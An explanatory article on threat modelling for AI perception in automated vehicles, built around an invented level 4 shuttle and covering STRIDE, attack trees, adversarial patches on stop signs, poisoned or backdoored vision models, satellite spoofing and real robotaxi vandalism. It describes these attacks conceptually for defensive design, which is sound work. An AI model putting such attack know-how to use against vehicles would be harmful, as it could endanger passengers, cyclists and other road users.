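# Threat modelling for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems used in safety-critical transport

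## What threat modelling is and why AI in transport needs it

Threat modelling is the practice of working out who might attack a system, how they could do it and what harm would follow, early enough to change the design. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a working group of fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough. Security engineers developed the practice for ordinary software, and *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that Microsoft's engineers have had a written method since 1999. Transport needs threat modelling because cars, shuttles, trains, ships and aircraft increasingly use AI models to interpret images and other sensor data, and a person who can make such a model err may be able to cause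 a collision.

In an invented example, a driverless shuttle runs on a fixed 6 km city route at up to 40 km/h. Its front camera reads stop and speed-limit signs. The shuttle also has lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), satellite positioning, a map that its maker updates over the air, and a remote operator who can step in.

A threat is a possible danger that might exploit a weakness in the shuttle. A glossary entry reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, divides threats into intentional ones, which come from an intelligent attacker, and accidental ones, such as human error, equipment malfunction or flood. Road-vehicle engineers analyse accidents in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and attacks in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Separate analysis is useful because an attacker, unlike ice on the camera lens,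 can choose to cause a failure at the busiest junction. A failure rate from a million ordinary kilometres is therefore a poor guide to how the camera will perform when somebody is looking for the one condition in which it fails.

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about a system, its possible attackers, their knowledge and access, and the harms that count. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker within the threat model can use to cause one of those harms. If the threat model leaves out people with access to the maintenance depot, a weakness that only they could use does not count as a vulnerability, even though it is still in the shuttle. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence the system. The *attack surface* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also includes points from which an attacker can extract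 data. The shuttle's attack surface includes the update server and the operator's radio link. It also includes every road sign on the route, which anyone can reach.

### How an automated vehicle drives

The classic design divides driving into a chain of steps. Sensing collects camera images, lidar measurements and satellite signals. Perception, which usually relies on neural networks, turns them into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and a stop sign on the right. Localisation compares the sensor data with the map to work out where the vehicle is. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the choice into steering, braking and motor commands.

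An error at one stage of this chain affects the stages after it. The planner works from the list of objects, not the image, so if the list lacks the stop sign, the planner cannot account for it unless the map records the sign. At 40 km/h the shuttle covers 11.1 metres a second, and with gentle braking of 2 m/s² it needs about 31 metres to stop. A camera that takes ten images a second delivers a new one every 1.1 metres, so a single misread image may not matter. An attacker needs the error to last through much of the approach.

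An end-to-end model replaces several or nearly all of these steps with a single network trained to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. Some of these models also output a list of objects. Without that list, engineers can't as easily test sign reading on its own or compare it with the map, so they have to look for vulnerabilities mainly in how the vehicle drives.

How much an error matters also depends on whether a person is there to catch it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 0 the human drives, with warnings or momentary help at most. A level 1 system assists with steering or speed, and a level 2 system with both, while the driver supervises constantly. A level 3 system does all the driving under set conditions but may ask a human to take over. A level 4 system does not need a human to take over within its operational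 design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A level 5 system has no such limits. The shuttle is a level 4 vehicle with no driver to notice a missed stop sign, and the remote operator may notice too late.

### Three tools from software security

A data-flow diagram shows where information comes from, what handles it and where it is stored. Shostack describes four kinds of element: external entities, which lie outside the designers' control; processes, meaning running code; data stores; and the data flows that connect them. Microsoft's engineers added trust boundaries, which separate elements with different levels of privilege. A typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements. On the shuttle's diagram, the map server is an external entity, the perception model is a process, and the link between server and vehicle crosses a trust boundary. The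 usual safeguard at such a crossing, given in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, is to authenticate the sender and treat the data as untrusted until they have been validated. The camera lens is also a trust boundary, but authentication doesn't work there because light from a stop sign carries no signature.

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Engineers ask which of the six could apply to each element of the diagram.

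| Category | Meaning | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making a false claim of identity | A stranger's computer poses as the map server |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Someone alters the stored map |
| Repudiation | Acting and then denying it | An operator waves the shuttle through a junction, denies it, and no log settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | Someone copies the perception model from a scrapped shuttle |
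| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Someone floods the operator's link with traffic |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights without authority | A technician's account acquires the power to change driving software |

Shostack does not claim that STRIDE applies everywhere, since it concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates. Microsoft warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch, and calls such thinking the most important and most difficult part of the work. Shostack had found that this advice meant nothing to many engineers, and compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. Both are probably right, which is a reason to describe the attackers in detail in writing rather than rely on the team to imagine them.

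The AI in the shuttle exposes another gap. An attacker could stick an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a model err when it appears in the camera's view, on a stop sign. This attack doesn't fit neatly into any of the six categories. It could loosely be classed as tampering or spoofing, but nobody has logged in under a false name or changed a stored file, and the camera has accurately recorded a real object. An engineer who checked the diagram for forged messages and altered files could easily miss it.

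An attack tree works backwards from the harm. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. The attacker needs only one branch under an OR node but every branch under an AND node. Analysts can give each leaf a value, such as its cost, and work upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. The small tree below uses invented costs and assumes that the shuttle stops if either the camera or the map indicates a stop sign.

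- The shuttle passes a stop sign without stopping (OR): €5,050
  - The planner gets no report of the sign (AND): €5,050
    - The camera model reports no sign (OR): €50
      - Someone removes or covers the sign: €50
      - Someone fixes an adversarial patch to the sign: €200
      - Someone plants hidden behaviour in the model during development and later displays the trigger for it: €100,000
    - The map shows no stop at that point (OR): €5,000
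      - Someone falsifies the satellite position far enough to mislead localisation: €5,000
      - Someone alters a map update: €40,000
  - The planner gets the report, but something overrides it (OR): €30,000
    - Someone takes over the remote operator's link: €30,000
    - Someone installs altered driving software: €60,000

Suppose roadworks put a temporary stop sign on the route and the map does not yet include it. This accidental map error cuts the cost of the map branch to zero and the cost of the whole attack from €5,050 to €50. The cheapest leaf also involves no machine learning. Schneier found something similar when he drew a tree for PGP, an email encryption program. People worried about the length of the encryption key, but the tree included many easier ways to read a message, such as recording what its owner typed.

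The euro figures are invented and deserve less trust than the structure. Shostack criticises an earlier scoring scheme at Microsoft for adding numbers without defining their scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation, and these figures are open to the same criticism. But the conclusion about the roadworks holds for any plausible prices, because it depends on an AND node losing one of its two conditions.

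### What learned components add

A programmer can usually trace a failure in ordinary software to a faulty instruction and correct it, but a neural network can fail even when every line of code is right. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, explain that developers build such models from data instead of a specification, so the training data define what the model does. They also point out that the size of the inputs makes exhaustive testing hard or impossible. Even for a thumbnail of a road sign, 32 pixels square with 256 levels for each of three colours, there are about 10^7,398 possible images, so any test set covers only a tiny fraction of them.

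An attacker can search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Let *x* be the image of a stop sign and *f*(*x*) the model's output, "stop". The attacker looks for a change δ, from the set Δ of changes they can make, such that *f*(*x* + δ) is not "stop". Δ depends on the attacker. An intruder in the shuttle's computer could alter every pixel slightly. Someone at the kerb with a sticker can alter the face of the sign a great deal but the rest of the scene hardly at all, and the sticker has to work from many distances and angles.

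*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites well-known cases in which altered images made automated vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made models classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The swerves are stronger evidence of danger because the vehicle itself moved unsafely. When one model mislabels a stop sign, the vehicle may still stop because its map shows a stop there.

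Training data can also introduce weaknesses. In a poisoning attack, someone inserts or changes training examples, or tampers with the model itself, before the vehicle is in use. This can create a backdoor, the hidden behaviour in the tree above, where the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a small mark on a sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that the risk grows as organisations build on models that others have trained. Training data can also have accidental gaps. If the images include few stop signs in low sun, the model may read such signs badly, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it just by choosing the right time of day. The taxonomy excludes accidental flaws, but a threat model for a real vehicle needs to include those an attacker could exploit.

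How well an attacker can search depends on what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker knows none of the internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. A grey-box attacker knows some of the internals, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sign-reading model, which everyone knows takes in images of traffic signs.

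Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces open to normal users. They say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. This ranking suits a model on a public website better than it suits the shuttle. A person at the kerb gets one trial each time the shuttle passes and learns only whether it braked, but someone who buys a scrapped shuttle may be able to study its model for months.

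Some cryptography comes with formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Most defences are used because they appear to work in practice. Testers therefore have to try to break them, and must first decide which attackers to imitate.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

Machine-learning researchers and security engineers mean different things by "threat model". In a machine-learning paper, it is a short list of assumptions about the attacker. Xiong and colleagues say the list usually covers the attack surface, the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and whether the attacker can influence training or only the inputs. A paper on sign reading might assume a white-box attacker who can change any pixel on the sign and wants any wrong label. Such a list is precise enough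 for another laboratory to repeat the test, but it typically leaves out the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings, such as maps, brakes and cyclists.

Security engineers more often use the term to mean the analysis of a whole system, with its diagrams, its list of threats and the remedy for each. Even they are not consistent. Shostack observes that someone who asks "what's your threat model?" wants the requirements, while someone who asks to see the threat model analysis wants a study of the design. This analysis covers the map and the operator's link, but its established versions predate most of the attacks on learned models. Breier and colleagues wrote in 2020 that existing risk frameworks did not extend naturally to machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues, who write about attacks on machine learning, leave attacks on the computers that run a model to traditional cybersecurity. Both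 fields can easily miss the roadworks attack, with its patch on the sign and gap in the map, because it needs a machine-learning weakness and an ordinary data fault at the same time.

The method described here combines the two. The engineer analyses the whole shuttle to identify which attackers, entry points and harms matter. Wherever a threat involves a learned component, the team adds the researcher's assumptions in enough detail for someone to run the attack as a test and judge the result by what the vehicle does. The team may also be able to use the attack for adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacked inputs so that it withstands similar ones.

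Microsoft asks that a written threat identify the attacker, any preconditions, the action and the consequences. An entry for the shuttle might describe an attacker who has no access to the vehicle but has studied the sign-reading model on a scrapped unit. In a few minutes at the kerb, the attacker fixes a printed pattern to a temporary stop sign that is not yet on the map. The camera model does not detect the sign during the last 31 metres of the approach, and the shuttle enters the junction at 40 km/h across the path of a cyclist.

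## Describing the deployment that the threat model must resemble

The threat to the cyclist depends on facts about one junction, including the gap in the map. Threat modelling therefore starts with a written description of how and where the system will operate.

### Why context decides what counts as a vulnerability

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, ask what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, the public identifiers that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities. They define a vulnerability as conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, written or implied. The policy depends on what the system is for, so they argue that nobody can identify a vulnerability without knowing the deployment. They give the example that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before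 aeroplanes were invented. Likewise, machine-learning systems had no vulnerabilities involving stickers on stop signs before self-driving cars existed.

Spring and colleagues discuss flaws in algorithms that every system using the algorithm would probably inherit. The classifier's weakness may be one of these, but the same weakness can matter a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another. If a road-maintenance office uses the shuttle's sign-reading model to sort photographs, a sticker on a stop sign leads to one wrong label, while on the shuttle it may kill someone.

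Spring and colleagues also explain why laboratory results often don't transfer to deployed systems. Machine-learning researchers declare what their attacker can do, whereas operational security teams investigate what attackers can do or have done. The most popular models in research allow only small changes to the input, largely because such changes are easy to analyse mathematically. Spring and colleagues find this limit implausible, since someone with permission to alter a file can usually alter all of it. Any limit on the attacker should therefore be based on conditions in the deployment. On the shuttle's route, a sticker that extends beyond the face of a sign would be conspicuous, and a passer-by may report a sign that someone has painted over.

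### What to record

A useful description covers the system boundary, operational design domain, sensors, models, data flows, trust boundaries, human roles, fallback behaviour and assets. Omitting each one causes a different kind of mistake.

An analyst who draws the system boundary too tightly leaves relevant parts of the deployment unexamined. *Autonomous Driving Security* (Hoque and Hasan) limits its threat model to the driving components and excludes connected-vehicle security. That suits a paper about driving algorithms, but on the shuttle it would exclude the map updates and the operator's link. *Symbiotic Analysis of Security Assessment and Penetration Tests Guiding Real L4 Automated City Shuttles* (Benyahya, Bergerat and colleagues, 2023) assesses a real level 4 shuttle in Geneva. It also focuses on the vehicle and sets aside the servers behind it, yet communication with those servers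 was rated among the highest risks. The researchers could not determine whether the vehicle authenticated the data it received.

Suppliers are also easy to leave outside the boundary. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), an EU risk assessment, warns that a supplier may have direct access to a vehicle, whether known or hidden. Such access would bypass many of the controls that EU vehicle approval requires.

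The team needs to know the operational design domain to judge the harm an attack could cause. The Geneva shuttle carried up to 15 passengers at an average of 18 km/h within 38 hectares, with a safety operator aboard. Benyahya and colleagues judged that attacks forcing it to stop posed no major safety risk on a quiet route at that speed, but could threaten lives in denser traffic. A vehicle has nearly five times as much kinetic energy at 40 km/h as at 18 km/h, so a team that applied the Geneva judgement to the invented shuttle would probably underestimate the danger.

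Sensors and models need separate entries. Benyahya and colleagues name the mobile and satellite antennas, the lidar, the odometer, the cameras and the on-board computer as assets, and their table of threats adds a gyroscope. These are all hardware, and the camera threats in the table are mostly physical, such as throwing paint at the camera, hitting it, or disrupting its image processing with sound. None of them involves altering a road sign. Hoque and Hasan count the decision-making algorithms as assets and road signs as entry points, and their threats include adversarial examples. The difference suggests that a team that lists only hardware will mostly find attacks on hardware. An entry for a model should give its version, its inputs and outputs, the origin of its training data and the confidence at which it reports an object.

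Data flows show how an error in one model reaches the rest of the vehicle. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes vulnerabilities found with full access to deployed machine-learning systems that had millions of users. The vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them. In some cases one model failed to stop an invalid input, and later models then processed data outside the range for which they were valid. The paper does not name the product or count the flaws, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in vehicles. It is still a good reason to write down the rules that connect the models.

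For the shuttle, these rules include what the planner does when the camera and map disagree, and whether the software remembers a sign that has left the camera's view, as some commercial cars do. They also set how many consecutive images must show a sign before the software accepts it. Evtimov and colleagues saw adversarial objects succeed in some video frames and fail in others, so this number could determine whether an attack works.

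If the diagram lacks a trust boundary at the camera lens, the team may trust an image as much as a signed map update.

Human roles need the same care, because it is easy to assume that a person will catch an error that they would see too late. Suppose the shuttle's remote operator sees the video half a second late and takes another 1.5 seconds to react. At 40 km/h, the shuttle travels 22 metres before it begins to brake and another 31 metres before it stops.

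Fallback behaviour is what the vehicle does when something fails. The Geneva shuttle stops immediately when it loses its satellite signal. Benyahya and colleagues therefore concluded that anyone with a suitable radio device, which cost them about 500 Swiss francs, could stop the shuttle from operating. If the description did not mention the fallback, jamming would look like the loss of one sensor among several.

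### Descriptions of real vehicles

L3Pilot, a European project that tested level 3 driving on public roads, had to describe vehicles from competing manufacturers. Its *Summary Report* (2021) names Audi, BMW, Ford, Toyota and Volvo Cars among the companies that led pilot sites. The security analysis in L3Pilot's *Legal requirements to AD piloting and cyber security analysis* (2019) covers the vehicle's architecture, its internal communications and the manufacturer's servers. The internal communications include the controller area network (CAN), which carries messages between the vehicle's control computers.

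*Controllability-aware Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for L3 Automated Driving Systems* (Laitinen, 2019) describes how analysts collected information from manufacturers with a questionnaire and made the answers anonymous. They then examined the attack surface for motorway driving, urban driving and parking. The project rated the resulting risks with *TARA+*, a method that takes into account how controllable the vehicle remains.

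Splitting the analysis by driving function is sensible because the same fault has different consequences in each. A vehicle that loses its camera for one second covers 36 metres at 130 km/h on a motorway, but less than 3 metres at 10 km/h in a car park. The drawback of anonymity is that an outsider can't match a weakness in the shared architecture to a particular car, though competitors may not have answered without it.

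L3Pilot's material also helps mark where outside data enter. *Cyber-Security for Automation* (Petit, 2020), a talk at the project's summer school, lists the vehicle's sensors, satellite positioning, live map updates, radio messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment, cloud services, and a local or remote operator.

Two publications from 2026 are more general. The NIS Cooperation Group assesses 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles across the EU and groups the top 14 under decision-making, vehicle control, communications, sensing, charging, cloud systems and suppliers. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, derive a reference architecture for vehicle vision and use it to identify attack surfaces. Neither describes a specific deployment, so they are more useful to a shuttle team as checklists than as a threat model.

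### The shuttle in full

The invented shuttle carries 12 passengers and runs from 6 am to 10 pm. Its operational design domain is the 6 km route at up to 40 km/h, in dry weather or rain, with at least 100 metres of visibility and no snow. The system boundary includes the vehicle, the map server, the operator's control room, the maintenance depot and the process that trains the models. It excludes the mobile network's equipment, because the team treats everything that arrives over the network as untrusted.

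The camera sends its images to two models on the on-board computer, one that reads signs and one that detects road users. A third model finds obstacles in the lidar data. Localisation starts from a rough satellite position and refines it by comparing the lidar data with the stored map. The planner receives the signs, the objects, the position and the map, and stops the shuttle if either the camera or the map indicates a stop sign.

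The shuttle receives updates from the map server and sends video to the remote operator over the mobile network. The operator supervises four shuttles and cannot steer them, but can order one to stop or permit it to proceed past a sign or obstacle. At the depot, technicians install driving software through a port and collect recordings of past journeys. The maker trains later versions of the models on some of these recordings, so a sign that someone alters today may appear in next year's training data.

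If a sensor fails or the position becomes uncertain, the shuttle stops in its lane and alerts the operator. A missed stop sign triggers neither response, because the camera is working and the model's output is the same as for a road with no sign.

| Asset | Where outside data enter | What an attacker could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Camera models | Light from signs, people and everything else in view | The shuttle misses a stop sign or a cyclist |
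| Lidar model | Laser light arriving at the sensor | The shuttle brakes for nothing or hits an obstacle |
| Position estimate | Satellite signals and lidar data | The planner consults the wrong part of the map |
| Stored map | Updates from the map server | A permanent stop disappears |
| Planning software | Software updates and the outputs of other components | The shuttle ignores a correctly detected sign |
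| Operator's channel | Messages over the mobile network | The shuttle proceeds on a stranger's permission |
| Depot port and accounts | Software and devices that technicians connect | Altered software reaches the whole fleet |
| Recordings and training data | Images from the street and from suppliers | A new model contains a backdoor |

The shuttle can authenticate map updates, operator messages and new software. It cannot authenticate the light that reaches its sensors, and its satellite receiver does not check who sent a signal. The first three assets in the table therefore depend on data that anyone near the route could influence.

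The NIS Cooperation Group's categories include charging, but the table does not mention it. The team must either add the depot's charger or record why it poses no threat, for instance because it exchanges no data with the vehicle.

The city emails the mapmaker about roadworks, and the change takes up to two days to reach the shuttle. This delay makes the attack on the cyclist's junction possible, but a diagram of the vehicle alone would not show it.

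### How much realism is enough

There is a good case for a simpler description, because a detailed one takes weeks of engineers' time and a new route, map or model can make parts of it wrong. PRISSMA, a French project, deliberately uses a generic architecture that analysts can reuse for many transport systems. It defines common components such as vehicles, a central station and roadside equipment, then the people who interact with them, including remote vehicle managers, and finally the assets.

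Outside researchers may have to describe a deployment without knowing all its details. Evtimov and colleagues observed that designers of machine-learning systems prefer to keep the details secret. Even physical access to a vehicle may not reveal enough. When Benyahya and colleagues sent false satellite signals to the Geneva shuttle, they saw no change in its behaviour. Without the shuttle's logs, they could not tell whether it had rejected the signals or whether the signals had been too weak or had never reached the roof antenna.

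A generic model omits some of the details that matter most. In Geneva, several of the highest-rated attacks were possible because the shuttle had active USB ports and a keyboard that let a user exit the manufacturer's program. A generic architecture is unlikely to include a prototype's keyboard, but an engineer could find it in a few minutes by looking inside the vehicle.

A reasonable compromise is to start with a generic architecture and add a detail only if changing it would alter an attacker's access, the route of an attack or the harm. This test would include the two-day map delay and leave out the colour of the shuttle's seats. The team should also note which threats depend on each detail, so that it only has to review those threats when the detail changes. For example, if the city raises the shuttle's top speed to 50 km/h, its stopping distance under gentle braking grows from 31 to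 48 metres, and the team needs to recheck every threat that relies on the old figure.

When a fact is unavailable, the analyst can work through each plausible answer. Suppose an outside researcher does not know how the planner combines the camera and map. If either one alone can make the shuttle stop, the attacker has to defeat both, as in the earlier attack tree. If the shuttle stops only when both indicate a sign, defeating the camera is enough, and the cost in that tree falls about a hundredfold. The researcher should therefore try hardest to find out how the planner combines them.

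## Choosing which adversaries to include

The description shows where outside data enter the shuttle, and the team must now decide whose tampering to defend against. Considering only vandals at the kerb will leave the depot unexamined. But if the team includes every possible attacker and assumes they have unlimited money and knowledge, almost every weakness counts as a vulnerability and the engineers have no reason to fix one before another.

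### What to write about each adversary

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) recommends adding cost to the usual list of an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, because people attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend. For a vehicle, it helps to be more specific and record the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, resources, time and tolerance of being caught.

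An attacker's goal determines which failures would satisfy them. Someone who wants to embarrass the company that runs the shuttle succeeds if the shuttle stands still for an hour, while someone who wants to injure a cyclist needs it to miss a sign at the right moment.

A threat model needs separate entries for each adversary's knowledge and access. Someone who knows every parameter of the sign-reading model may have access only to the sign, while a depot technician may be able to replace the model's file without understanding how the model works.

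Resources include money, equipment, skill and helpers. Time includes preparation, since an attacker may work on a scrapped unit for months before spending a few minutes at the kerb. Tolerance of being caught matters because the shuttle runs on a public route and films its surroundings. Many people would not stand in front of it for long, but someone who plans to post a video of the attack has no reason to hide.

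### Seven profiles for the shuttle

The profiles below are invented, and the sums are rough guesses.

| Adversary | Goal | Knowledge of the AI | Access | Resources and time | Tolerance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Amusement, an audience | None | Kerb, passenger seat | €100, an afternoon | High if the penalty is small |
| Protester | Stop or discredit the service | None, or published research | Kerb, passenger seat | €1,000, many helpers, weeks | Often high |
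| Thief or extortionist | Money | Black-box, or grey-box with inside help | Parked shuttle, mobile network | €50,000, months | Low |
| Insider | Revenge, money | Grey-box or white-box | Depot port, staff accounts | Little money, years of permitted access | Low, since logs name the user |
| Supplier | Hidden control, money | White-box for the parts it supplies | Models, data and software before delivery | Large budget, years | Very low |
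| Competitor | Copy the technology, discredit the service | White-box if it extracts the model from a scrapped shuttle | Scrapped unit, public road | €500,000, months | Very low |
| State | Disrupt the city, prepare sabotage | White-box through theft or pressure | Any entry point, including suppliers | Millions, years | Wants to stay hidden but does not fear arrest |

Adversaries' motives are often hard to establish, so the team should base its tests on what each adversary knows and can access. The prankster and the protester can both put an object in the shuttle's path, so one test covers both. They still need separate rows because a protest group can stop every shuttle on the route at once and come back the following week.

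Adversaries can also use attacks they could not have developed themselves. If a competitor's engineer worked out a pattern that hides stop signs and somebody published it, a prankster could print it without understanding it. The team should therefore consider what each adversary could obtain as well as what they could develop.

The team may leave out an adversary or an attack if it records why. No change to the shuttle could stop a state from shutting down the city's mobile network, so the team can reasonably exclude that attack. It must still include the loss of the network, because the shuttle has to stop safely whatever the cause. A state that works through a supplier should also stay in the threat model, since the maker can inspect what it buys.

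### What people have done to robotaxis

Press reports about robotaxis give some evidence of who interferes with driverless vehicles and how. In July 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel urged people in San Francisco to place traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which was enough to make a car stop. Fortune (2023) reported that the campaign came just before a state regulator considered expanding both services, and that the group told participants to make sure the car was empty.

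In summer 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer, arranged for 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at once. The cars waited about ten minutes and left. Each no-show cost $5, or $250 in total, according to Carscoops. Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* that Waymo responded to the pile-up by disabling rides until the next morning.

A longer campaign began in Denver in September 2026, when Waymo opened its service there. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police link one man to about 30 egg-throwing incidents. He also boxed cars in with traffic cones. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that Waymo put its costs at about $2,000, mainly from taking cars out of service for cleaning. That is roughly $67 an incident. The district attorney's office declined to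 bring charges because it saw no damage.

It is unclear which row of the table this man belongs in. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, notes that his car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to Lyft drivers. Lyft is a rival service, which suggests a commercial grievance but does not prove one. His tolerance of being caught is easier to judge, since he carried on for weeks in front of cars covered in cameras.

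None of these people needed to know anything about the cars' models. They exploited caution that the designers had intended. Tangermann explains that Waymo's cars treat cones as marking places they must not enter, and engineers can't simply remove that rule, because a car that ignored cones would endanger road workers. Attacks on availability, which stop a service from running, are therefore easy to carry out, and the defender may have to accept some of them to keep the cars safe.

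Such attacks can also endanger passengers. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, describes a man covering a robotaxi's sensors with passengers inside and vandals spray-painting a car while three women were trapped in it. It cites a newspaper report that Waymo told riders it would not remotely order a car to leave while someone stood nearby. Unlike the Geneva shuttle, the invented shuttle has no safety operator aboard, so its threat model should list passengers being trapped by an attacker as a separate harm.

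The shuttle takes no bookings, so mass booking would not work on it. Its scarce resource is the remote operator, who supervises four vehicles. Four people with a cone each could stop all four vehicles at once, and the operator would have to deal with one while passengers in the other three waited.

These reports are poor evidence of how common different kinds of attack are. Journalists hear about a blocked street or an egged car, but an altered sign that made a car brake late might look like an ordinary fault.

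### What researchers assume and what practitioners report

Academic work on driving has concentrated on much better-informed attackers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers that appeared up to early 2022 in *SoK*, and found that 66.7% of the attacks assumed white-box knowledge. That figure is now dated, and they already saw a shift towards attackers who know less.

Grosse and colleagues tested such assumptions against practice. Between April and July 2023, they recruited 271 people who worked with AI in industry to answer an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions. They asked whether outsiders could reach the training data, submit inputs, see the outputs or obtain the model itself, and then checked which published attacks each combination of answers would allow.

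Only 4.1% of respondents reported the access needed for a white-box attack with adversarial examples. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. About a quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access at all.

The survey also compared how many queries published attacks need with how many respondents allow an attacker. Of 11 published black-box attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Another 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% allowed an unlimited number.

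An attacker beside the shuttle's route gets one query each time a shuttle passes. If one passes a given sign every ten minutes during its 16-hour day, the attacker can make 96 queries a day, so an attack that needs 1,000 would take more than ten days. The attacker would have to keep changing the sign in public throughout that time.

A further 7.4% of respondents said outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs, much like someone standing at the kerb. An attacker in that position can try a transfer attack, in which they prepare the altered input on a substitute model they can inspect and then use it on the target model. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on such attacks.

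The survey is better evidence about industry in general than about vehicles. About 25 respondents (9.2%) worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and the results do not report their answers separately. A quarter of all respondents left at least one of the four access questions unanswered. The answers also cover only the access that respondents know about. Someone who has never considered that a model could be taken from a scrapped vehicle would probably answer that outsiders can't obtain it.

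### The dispute over white-box attackers

The case against planning for white-box attackers is that they don't seem to occur in practice. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The title refers to the gradients that white-box attackers compute to measure how each part of the input affects the output.

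They then looked at a system under real attack. A security company gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that were hard for its deep-learning phishing detector to classify. Most of the pages differed from anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small sample of the others, they found tricks that had been used for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector. The teams in first and third place needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

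Apruzzese and colleagues conclude from this evidence that threat models should account for the resources an attack requires, including human effort. Only three of the 88 papers they reviewed on attacks and defences gave a cost in money. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders can neither see the model nor query it.

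Evidence from phishing is a weak guide to how attackers would target vehicles. A phishing gang can send thousands of pages from a safe distance and loses little when most of them fail, so it has little reason to work on better ones. An attacker who wants to cause one collision at one junction might find months of preparation worthwhile. Apruzzese and colleagues also leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

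Their critics can accept all of this and still want white-box tests, because secrecy can fail. In the practitioner survey, 7.7% of respondents said their model was publicly available, and 48.1% said they started from a third party's model and trained it further. If the shuttle's maker did the same with a public model, an attacker could use that model as a good substitute for preparing a transfer attack. An attacker might also get the finished model from a former employee who kept a copy, or from a scrapped vehicle.

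Even if the maker encrypts the parameters, someone with a scrapped unit may be able to feed it images all day and watch the results. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes instead of using gradients, keeping whichever works best. This might take minutes on a workbench, whereas it would take weeks at the kerb.

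White-box tests can also expose a defence that only appears to work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that made gradients useless to standard attacks without making the model much safer. The researchers got past seven of the nine published defences they examined, using attacks designed for each one. A team that tried only the standard attacks could have mistaken any of those seven for an effective defence and used it in a vehicle.

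The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Apruzzese and colleagues are right that white-box attacks are a poor guide to what will happen to a shuttle in an ordinary week, and the robotaxi incidents support them. But when a model's error could kill someone, the maker also needs to know how bad the result would be if the model leaked. White-box tests are relatively easy for the maker to run because it already has the model.

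### A rule for including them

A team should include a white-box attacker when someone listed in its table could plausibly obtain the model during the vehicle's working life and the resulting error could injure someone. It should also ask what the attacker would gain over a simpler method. An attacker can stop the shuttle with a cone that costs a few euros, without using gradients, so the team can leave out white-box attacks that only cause an unnecessary stop at low speed. It should keep attacks that cause sudden braking that might injure passengers or lead to a rear-end collision.

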